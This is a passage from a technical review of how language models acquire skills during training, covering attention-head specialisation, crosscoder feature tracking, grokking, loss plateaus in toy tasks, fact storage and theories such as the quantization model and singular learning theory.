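In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (ICLR 2024), Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied grammar in BERT by following its training and intervening during it, instead of patching a finished checkpoint. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object.

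This specialisation appeared abruptly, while the loss was falling steeply. The model's scores on grammar tests rose afterwards. This order makes it plausible that the attention patterns supported the new abilities, but timing alone can't establish that.

The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training loss that discouraged attention between grammatically connected words. Models trained with this penalty failed to develop normal grammatical abilities. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were necessary for those abilities, although the penalty could also have blocked other useful information from passing between the same words.

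When the researchers applied the penalty only briefly and then lifted it, the finished model outperformed one trained normally. They concluded that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies during training. A structure can therefore be necessary for a skill even if learning it as early as possible isn't best for the model.

### Following features across checkpoints

The experiments so far begin with a skill or a type of head that researchers already had in mind. Sparse autoencoders allow a broader search. They rebuild each internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. One feature might respond to plural nouns, for example. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for where particular concepts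 appear across checkpoints, layers and model sizes.

Features are hard to match across checkpoints when each checkpoint has its own dictionary. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. Each feature keeps the same index across checkpoints, but its direction and strength can change. If its strength is near zero at step 500 and high at step 5,000, the feature appeared between those steps.

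In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31) and based on 100 features that another language model had rated for complexity.

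In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that responded to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the two-step mechanism, but the dates are later than expected, since Pythia models can already copy random strings by about step 1,000. The features came from a single middle layer and had to meet a narrow definition, so they may be later refinements of the skill rather than its origin. The date a feature appears therefore can't be assumed to be the date the model gained the capability.

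Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered for subject-verb agreement, using phrases like "The teachers near the desk". They ranked the features by estimated effect. Removing the top few tens was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only the top few tens was enough to restore it. Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that marked the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". The model's main features for the task kept changing during training.

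*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found similar turnover in models of about one billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy on agreement tests rose from about 50% after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, then levelled off. Early on, the features with the most effect included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". Later ones responded to broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. New features kept appearing long after accuracy had stopped improving. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, separate features for individual languages tended to merge into shared ones, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

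To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues calculated what share of a feature's effect occurred at each one. A preposition detector had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so almost all of its effect on agreement occurred at the last checkpoint. They estimated these effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. They acknowledge that such estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship, and that labelling features involves judgement.

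The choice of checkpoints can also produce an apparent pattern. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the output weights of Pythia-1B, and 24% of its features seemed to peak early and then fade. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%. A claim that features appear or disappear at a certain point in training is much safer if it still holds after refitting the crosscoder with different checkpoints.

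## Reproducing abrupt learning in small controlled models

A language model learns thousands of skills at once from text that nobody has fully described, so even a careful patching experiment leaves other explanations possible. Researchers can rule out many of them by training small models on data they design themselves. They know the rule that generated the data, can change one property of the data at a time, and can do hundreds of training runs, often on a single GPU.

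Suppose a researcher suspects that models are slow to learn some skills because they don't know which earlier tokens to attend to. An experiment could go like this:

1. Choose the property to isolate, in this case finding the right positions.
2. Build data with a known solution. If a list of random numbers comes before the sums of its neighbouring pairs, each sum depends on exactly two known positions.
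3. Vary one factor, such as the length of the list, while keeping the arithmetic and the model the same. Use several seeds.
4. Intervene on the suspected bottleneck. Give the model the right positions and see whether it learns sooner, then give it some other part of the solution as a control.
5. Look for the same signs in the checkpoints of a language model.

Baherwani and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, moving from Pythia's attention heads to artificial tasks with bits and coloured cells, but used the same logic.

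### Grokking on modular arithmetic

Grokking is a sudden gain in accuracy on unseen examples long after a model has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using transformers with about 400,000 parameters. The models learned tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

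In the best-known run, a model trained on half of all division problems modulo 97. It answered those almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million to reach almost perfect accuracy.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of ways to rearrange five objects, when models trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median learning time by 40–50%, so five such cuts would make learning take roughly five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen examples tended to rise together. But on the formula x³ + xy² + y, models failed to generalise in the time allowed even with 95% of the table.

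Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It turned addition into rotation around a circle:

1. The network represents the first number, a, by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a point on a circle. It does the same for the second number, b. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
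2. The attention and feed-forward layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 only if c is right.
4. The network adds up these scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency alone would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five frequencies counted equally, this wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the correct one.

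To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss a lot. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was noise that slightly hurt performance. This explanation is about as complete as a mechanistic explanation gets, because it is short, covers the whole calculation and has held up under attempts to disprove it.

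Knowing the algorithm also let them look for it earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before performance changes suddenly. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when only those five are removed, so it rises as the model relies more on them.

| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training set) | What happened |
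|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, so the model was not yet using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped |

The network had therefore learned the general method well before its test accuracy jumped. Accuracy jumped as weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, removed the memorised answers that were interfering with that method.

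Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only after studying the finished network, and could not use them to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as typical of progress measures. It also reports a more general account, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Experiments confirmed two new predictions of this account. A network that has grokked can lose the skill if training continues on too few examples (ungrokking), and near the critical amount of data a network may generalise late and only partly (semi-grokking).

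Weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking, since Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Batch size may be one reason for the difference. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, whereas Power and colleagues normally used small random batches and found that the resulting noise helped models generalise.

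The delay also depends on the experimental setup. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, mainly by controlling the overall size of the weights at the start of training. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, and could induce it on arithmetic by adding irrelevant dimensions to the input. Still, *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks.

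### What happens during a plateau

Unlike grokking, abrupt learning doesn't require a fixed training set that the model can fit before it generalises. Even when a model is trained on new examples at every step, so that training and test loss are practically the same, both can stay flat for a long time and then fall together. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks more data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still dropped sharply. Most of the text in a language model's pretraining is new to the model, so abrupt learning is usually a better comparison than grokking.

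Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied abrupt learning with a task much like the example above. A model reads 16 random numbers, copies the first, then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that starts 5, 9, 14, the output starts 5, 14, 6. They used a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and trained it on 256 new sequences at each step.

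The model quickly learned to copy the first number, but the overall loss then stalled. Within about 50 steps, around 80% of its output tokens were identical to the token that followed. The model produced almost the same output at every position because its internal states at different output positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction).

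Repetition in the training data doesn't explain this. Gopalani and Hu also trained a model on running totals, in which no number appeared twice in a row. The model still used only a few different numbers in each answer. When the correct output was a single number repeated throughout, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetitive answers therefore seem easy for a transformer to learn, though it is unclear why.

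Gopalani and Hu found that attention improved during the plateau. The share of attention on the correct positions rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved.

The study tested whether attention was the bottleneck by multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training. The model learned sooner, and the peak similarity between its internal states fell to about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 instead made the plateau much longer. The study also took parts from a fully trained model, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau disappeared when the trained parts were the attention and embeddings, but remained when they were the feed-forward layer or the embeddings alone. This contrast is the study's best evidence that attention was the bottleneck, because if starting with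 any trained parts helped, it would have done so in every case.

The result explains how long the plateau lasts. But shortening a plateau doesn't explain why the loss falls so sharply at the end, as *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) points out about another proposed cause.

### How the data determines the length of the plateau

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for when a model will learn to attend to the right token. In their simplest task, a model reads T random vectors, each with d numbers, and must apply a fixed calculation to the last one. The model has to learn both the calculation and which vector to apply it to.

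They reduced the training process to two quantities that start at zero. One, w, measures how much of the calculation the model has learned. The other, Δ, measures how much higher the last vector's attention score is than the others'. Early in training:

- w grows at the rate (1 + Δ) / (√d × T)
- Δ grows at the rate w / (√d × T)

At first only w can grow, and it grows slowly because the last vector gets just 1/T of the attention. Once w is above zero, Δ begins to grow, and each then speeds up the other. The loss barely changes for a long time and then drops. If leaving the plateau means that the loss has fallen by a fraction ε, the time this takes is about

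(√d × T / 2) × ln(ε × √d × T)

With 64 numbers per vector and ε = 0.8, increasing T from 512 to 1,024 makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long. Quadrupling d has the same effect.

Repeating the relevant vector in the sequence shortens the plateau. If the vector appears B times, it starts with B times as much attention, and T/B replaces T in the formula. In simulations, the plateau lasted for 1.51 × T^0.99 × B^−0.99 × d^0.49, with exponents very close to the predicted 1, −1 and 0.5.

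Repeating the same content across sequences also shortens the plateau. If a share p of the sequences have the same vector in the relevant position, the plateau becomes shorter by a factor of about √(p²d + (1−p)²), which is 1.8 when d is 64 and p is 20%. The model quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector, which leads it to attend to that position, and this attention helps it learn everything else. But the advantage is temporary, and in realistic models too much repetition leads to overfitting.

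The formula became less accurate when Zucchet and colleagues switched to a standard two-layer transformer and a common optimizer. Longer sequences still lengthened the plateau and repetition still shortened it, but its length now varied as d^1.29 × T^0.80 × B^−0.80. Doubling d made the plateau about 2.4 times as long, instead of the predicted 1.4 times.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested a task that induction heads can solve. The model reads a list of paired symbols, then sees the first symbol of one pair again and must give its partner. Doubling the number of pairs made learning take nearly five times as long, while doubling the number of different symbols made it take 1.7 times as long. They suggest that the number of pairs matters so much because two attention layers have to learn their patterns together. Repetition within sequences made learning up to four times faster, and repetition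 across sequences up to twice as fast. With too much repetition, however, models could learn shortcuts that failed on ordinary examples, such as always choosing the most frequent partner.

### How models store facts and retrieve them

If a language model correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography or from the exact question and answer in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained models on biographies of these people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

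A model could complete the biographies almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about them. Success depended on how many different ways the biographies stated the same facts:

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, with the facts always in the same order | 41% |
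| One wording, with the sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in random order | 96.6% |

A bigger model and more training didn't solve the problem. With one biography per person, a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes through the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When every biography had the same order, a probe could identify someone's employer only about 2% of the time before the model had read the other facts. Just before the employer's name, the probe was almost always right. The model had learned something like "the person born on this date who studied at this university works here", which is useless when a question gives only a name. With varied biographies, the probe could identify nearly all six facts as soon as the model had read the name.

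So a fine-tuned model that can't answer a question may still have seen the fact in pretraining, and may even have stored it in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Rewording the training text is one solution, and adding questions to pretraining is another. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Giving some people many varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one.

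Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to study when models learn facts. They tested each model on new wordings, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence. They also calculated the lowest possible loss for a model that had learned how common each answer was but nothing about any individual. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for instance, that loss would be ln 100, or about 4.6.

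Their 44-million-parameter models reached this level quickly, stayed there, and then began to learn about individuals. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. To see what changed during the plateau, the researchers saved attention patterns from one model at different points in training and imposed them on a new model throughout its training. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because they directed attention to words such as "born in" and away from the person's name.

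As in the simpler tasks, uneven data shortened the plateau. The plateau was shortest when a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their popularity rank raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 25 times as often as the hundredth. But the model then took longer to learn about rare people, so the best fixed mixture depended on the length of training. Starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later worked better than either approach alone.

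Models began to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as they learned facts about familiar ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost much of its old knowledge within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network with no attention forgot in the same way, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, where such models store most of their facts.

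### Training on artificial data before text

Experiments on small models suggest that learning where to attend is often the slow part of training. If so, training a language model on artificial data first might help it learn faster. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tried this with strings of brackets. In the most useful kind, every bracket eventually closes, but pairs of different types can overlap, as in ([{])}. To predict such a string, a model must keep track of several open brackets at once, much as a reader must remember the subject of a long sentence until its verb appears.

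After training on about 30 million tokens of brackets, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that another model reached with 1.63 billion tokens of ordinary text. That is 33% fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

Several controls, run on a smaller model, make it unlikely that any early training would have done as well:

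- Random strings made the later language model worse.
- Strings that simply repeated themselves, such as 123123, didn't lower its loss.
- Artificial strings with the same short-range statistics as the brackets, but without the matching rule, helped less than real brackets.
- Extra ordinary text helped less than the same amount of the best bracket data.

Too much bracket training also did harm, so the amount needs tuning.

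Hu and colleagues then checked whether the model reused what it had learned from brackets. Before training the model on text, they identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After that training, the model worked much better with only those heads than with only the other half or a random half. The heads were especially useful for syntax and less useful for the forms of words.

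Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained language models on grids of coloured cells that change according to a rule. A small random network supplied a new rule for every sequence, so the model had to infer the rule from what it had already seen. A three-billion-parameter model that started with 164 million tokens of this data later had 6% lower perplexity on web text than a model trained without it, and reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. In tests with smaller models, starting with the grids worked better than starting with ten times as much ordinary text.

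When Lee and colleagues reset parts of the model before training it on text, resetting the attention layers removed the most benefit. They also found that the model had 22 times as many heads with a pattern typical of induction heads as a random network. A random network has very few such heads, however, so this doesn't show that the grids are better than text at producing them.

The gains on reasoning tests were mostly small. On grade-school maths problems, for example, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The longest run used 98 billion tokens, so the benefit could still disappear over the trillions of tokens that current models train on. Lee and colleagues compared their grids with properly nested brackets, not the overlapping brackets that had worked best for Hu and colleagues, so it is unclear whether grids or overlapping brackets make the better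 first stage.

Both studies show that a model can learn something useful for language from data without words or meaning, but they don't show that models trained only on text learn language in the same order.

### Which findings apply to language models

Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group later used Llama-7B, a model already pretrained on ordinary text, to confirm their finding about varied restatements.

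Gopalani and Hu found repetition and near-parallel internal states in language models too. They tested early checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 100 simple science questions. The average similarity between internal states rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo 2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint, and fell to 0.43 by step 600. But these symptoms could have other causes in language models, and Gopalani and Hu did not test this by altering attention in those models. Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiments in Pythia provide more direct evidence that attention patterns hold back some skills, though only simple ones such as copying.

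There is also good evidence that repetition helps language models form induction heads, since Chen and colleagues made them form sooner in Pythia by duplicating repetitive training samples. The evidence that the timing formulas apply to language models is weaker. Longer sequences delayed learning in Zucchet and colleagues' tasks, but Aoyama and colleagues found the reverse in models trained on web text, where induction heads formed after about 35% fewer updates when the context size was doubled. A likely reason is that the artificial tasks score only one answer per sequence, so extra tokens are just a distraction, while in ordinary text each extra token is another prediction to learn from and another chance for repetition.

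The circular addition algorithm is specific to small networks trained on one task, and Nanda and colleagues say the same of their progress measures. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that individual skills have similar plateaus during training on natural text.

A toy task's design can also predetermine the result. Zucchet and colleagues designed their first task so that only one token mattered, so a model had to learn focused attention. Their task with paired symbols is a fairer test because it doesn't impose a particular attention pattern. Gopalani and Hu's main task has a similar bias, because the arithmetic is easy and the hard part is finding the right two numbers among 16. In Nanda and colleagues' task, the input contains only two numbers, so the long delay can hardly come from searching for them. Both tasks produce a plateau followed by a sudden improvement, so we can't identify the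 bottleneck from the shape of a learning curve alone.

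## Explaining why skills arrive abruptly while loss falls smoothly

When a small network is trained on one task, its loss often plateaus and then drops. A language model's overall loss falls almost smoothly, even though many of its skills appear suddenly. Four theories address this puzzle, but they partly explain different aspects of it. The quantization model treats the smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains why gradient descent would produce a jump at all. Singular learning theory treats a jump as a switch between solutions that balance accuracy against complexity differently. Theories of composition explain why skills built from other skills appear late and improve steeply.

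### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from three assumptions:

- Predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
- Models learn the most frequently used quanta first.
- Use falls as a power of rank. The share of tokens that need the kth quantum is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is some positive number.

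In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. Its loss is b if the model lacks that quantum and a if the model has it. After learning the first n quanta, a model's average loss is therefore a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that need some later quantum. Adding up 1/k^(1+α) for every k above n gives roughly 1/(α × n^α), so

loss − a ≈ constant × n^(−α)

This is a power law, like the ones researchers measure. Suppose α is 1 and a missing skill adds 2 to the loss on a token:

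| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Average loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.116 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.0012 |

Learning the 100th skill lowers the average loss by only about 0.0001, too little to see on a loss chart. But on the tokens that depend on that skill, the right answer becomes about seven times as likely.

To turn this into a law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so ten times the parameters hold ten times the skills. For data, they assume that a model must see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, so rare skills require much more text and the loss falls with the exponent α/(1 + α) instead of α. In the example, ten times the text yields only about 3.2 times the skills. The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a skill is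 inversely proportional to its frequency.

So loss should fall more slowly with data than with model size, which can be tested. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for size, which implies 0.071 for data, but their data exponent was 0.095, contradicting the prediction. Results from another study mostly fall on the predicted side, and Michaud and colleagues consider the published figures too messy to settle the matter. They measured a size exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, which implies 0.077 for training steps, but the exponent they measured for steps was only 0.037 to 0.06.

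The theory does better on data that the researchers designed to fit it. They trained networks on 500 tasks with α set to 0.4. Each task was to compute whether an odd number of three particular bits, out of 100, were 1. Loss on individual tasks plateaued and then dropped, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. But the time to learn a task varied as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so the average loss fell faster with training than the theory predicts.

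*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for model size and training steps are equal, as they would be if the number of learned skills grew in proportion to the number of steps. Pythia's exponents are unequal in the direction that favours the quantization model, though neither theory correctly predicts the size of the gap.

Michaud and colleagues also treat model size and data as separate limits, whereas in practice developers can partly make up for less of one with more of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) modifies the theory so that the two together determine how many skills a model learns. The benefit of a larger model then depends on how much unique text is available.

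### Looking for separate skills in a language model

If a model uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, the weight changes that would improve one prediction should also improve the other. Michaud and colleagues used this idea to search for quanta in the smallest of the Pythia models they studied. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, left out those it could predict by simple copying, and computed the gradient of the loss on each. Then they grouped tokens with similar gradients.

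Many of the groups made sense. One contained places where the text continued a numerical sequence, though the numbers differed. From Pythia's size exponent, the theory predicts that group sizes fall as rank to the power −1.08, and the measured power was −1.24. This is a weak test because the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial tasks when the true value was −1.4.

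A more serious difficulty is that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, not just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta. Kangaslahti and colleagues offer some support, since they found sudden improvements along particular weight directions while the loss on individual tokens fell smoothly. But a theory that attributes sharp curves to one quantum and gradual curves to many can fit almost any curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) takes a middle position, in which models learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

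The best evidence from realistic training comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each test-set token over training, which gave the time, size and sharpness of its main drop. The drops had very similar shapes once the researchers lined them up. Many drops came early and progressively fewer came later, roughly following a power law.

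Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop in loss with the same average shape, placed at the time that token's loss fell. This was enough to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell. The method also worked across 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 models of different sizes, up to about 6 billion parameters.

This shows that the timing of the drops largely determines the shape of the smooth curve. It is weaker evidence that each drop is a single all-or-nothing event, because an S-shaped fit finds one main drop even if a token's loss fell in several stages. When the team used the measured times to give more weight to text whose tokens were due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

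### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly, and a model with only two weights shows why they might. This model multiplies its input x by a and then by b, while the right answer is s times x. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

- a grows at the rate b × (s − ab)
- b grows at the rate a × (s − ab)

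Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, so when both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. If they start out equal, their product u = ab grows at the rate 2u(s − u). With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.01:

| Time | ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.002 |

Half of the improvement comes between times 4 and 5, although the same equation governs the whole run. The point where both weights are zero is a saddle. The gradient is zero at that point, so a network that started exactly there would never learn, but the loss falls in some directions away from it.

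The product reaches half its final value after a time of about ln(s/u₀)/(2s), where u₀ is its starting value. In the example, this time is 4.6. If a second pair of weights learns a pattern half as strong (s = 0.5), it gets halfway at about 8.5. The first pair has long finished by then, so the combined loss drops, levels off and drops again.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) worked this out for deep linear networks, which Simon and colleagues count among the solvable cases behind learning mechanics. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) applied the same kind of equation to separate skills, with more frequent skills giving a stronger signal. Frequent skills therefore arrive first, after a wait roughly inversely proportional to the signal's strength, much as the quantization model assumes. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of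 shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that a certain type of two-layer network learns each pattern abruptly while its total loss follows a smooth power law. In these cases the two theories are complementary, since one explains the abrupt jumps and the other explains how they add up to a smooth loss curve.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the idea to neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters common in image networks) and attention heads. They proved that a wide network can behave for a time like a narrower one, for instance when two units have identical weights. In the cases they studied, training from small weights first approaches a solution that one unit could express, then one that needs two, and so on. The loss plateaus each time training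 approaches a saddle.

The cause of the wait depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the wait comes from the data, because the network learns strong patterns faster than weak ones. In a simplified form of attention, it comes mainly from the random starting weights. These weights grow faster than exponentially, so a small lead becomes a large one. For example, if a weight grows at a rate equal to its own square, a weight that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, while one that starts at 0.009 has reached only 0.08 by then.

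This leads to different predictions, which the group's simulations confirmed. Adding neurons to a linear network hardly changed its learning curve, but adding attention heads shortened the plateaus. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in the linear network but not in the attention model. The effect of adding heads is another explanation for Baherwani and colleagues' finding that transformers with more heads learned their artificial tasks sooner.

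*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) found that widening a network can instead lengthen the plateaus, if the starting weights shrink quickly enough as the width grows. Anyone who tests the theory by changing width therefore needs to report how the starting weights changed too.

The theory is much less secure for full language models. Zhang and colleagues' analysis covers two-layer networks, and they do not generally expect such stages with large random starting weights or with some common nonlinearities. Gopalani and Hu note that the results for transformers require strong assumptions, such as starting weights close to zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how deep networks leave the first saddle, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the rest of training in such networks as an open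 problem.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces gradient descent with an idealised Bayesian learner. This learner considers every possible setting of the weights and favours those that fit the data. Its preference for one region of settings over another depends on a quantity called free energy, which is roughly

n × loss + λ × ln n

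where n is the number of examples and λ measures the effective complexity of the solutions in that region. The learner prefers whichever region has the lower total.

Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while a better one has a loss of 0.45 and λ = 60. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 569 and 864, so the learner favours the crude solution. The totals are equal at about 9,100 examples. At 9,600 examples, about 5% more, the learner favours the better solution by a factor of about two billion. Its preference has moved between two solutions that were there from the start, without one gradually changing into the other.

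The complexity λ is the local learning coefficient, not a count of parameters. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Each direction in which the loss curves upward adds a half to λ. With ten directions, λ is 5 if the loss curves upward in all of them, but only 2 if six have no effect on the loss. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost equally well.

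No one can measure this volume directly in a large network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes how to estimate the coefficient by sampling:

1. Start at a checkpoint and record its loss.
2. Take many small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, plus a pull back towards the checkpoint.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ, where n is the sample size and β controls how strongly the loss restricts the wandering.

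If the average loss is 2.05, the checkpoint's loss is 2.00 and nβ is 2,000, the estimate is 2,000 × 0.05 = 100. The estimate depends on β and on the strength of the pull, so both should stay fixed when comparing checkpoints. The theory also defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient while small transformers learned either language or linear regression, and divided training into stages where the coefficient changed direction. In the language model, these stages roughly matched learning which tokens follow each other, learning longer phrases, forming heads that attend to the previous token, and forming induction heads. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026),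 later researchers refined the measure and used it to study how individual attention heads specialise.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, where memorising and general solutions can both fit the training examples. When two solutions have equal loss, the learner should prefer the one with the lower coefficient. *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle to reason about which algorithm a network will adopt. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a similar prediction for reinforcement learning, that training should move from simple, poor strategies to complex, good ones.

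The main weakness is the step from a Bayesian learner to a real training run, which *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) acknowledges. It treats the optimizer's path as Bayesian learning, derives predictions and then tests them on ordinary networks. So far, researchers have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to events they already knew about. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reported that no one had yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

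### Skills built from other skills

A composite skill may need several basic abilities at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image generators trained on artificial data, assumes that a model learns the basic abilities independently and never forgets them. If the model has each ability with probability p, it has all n with probability p^n.

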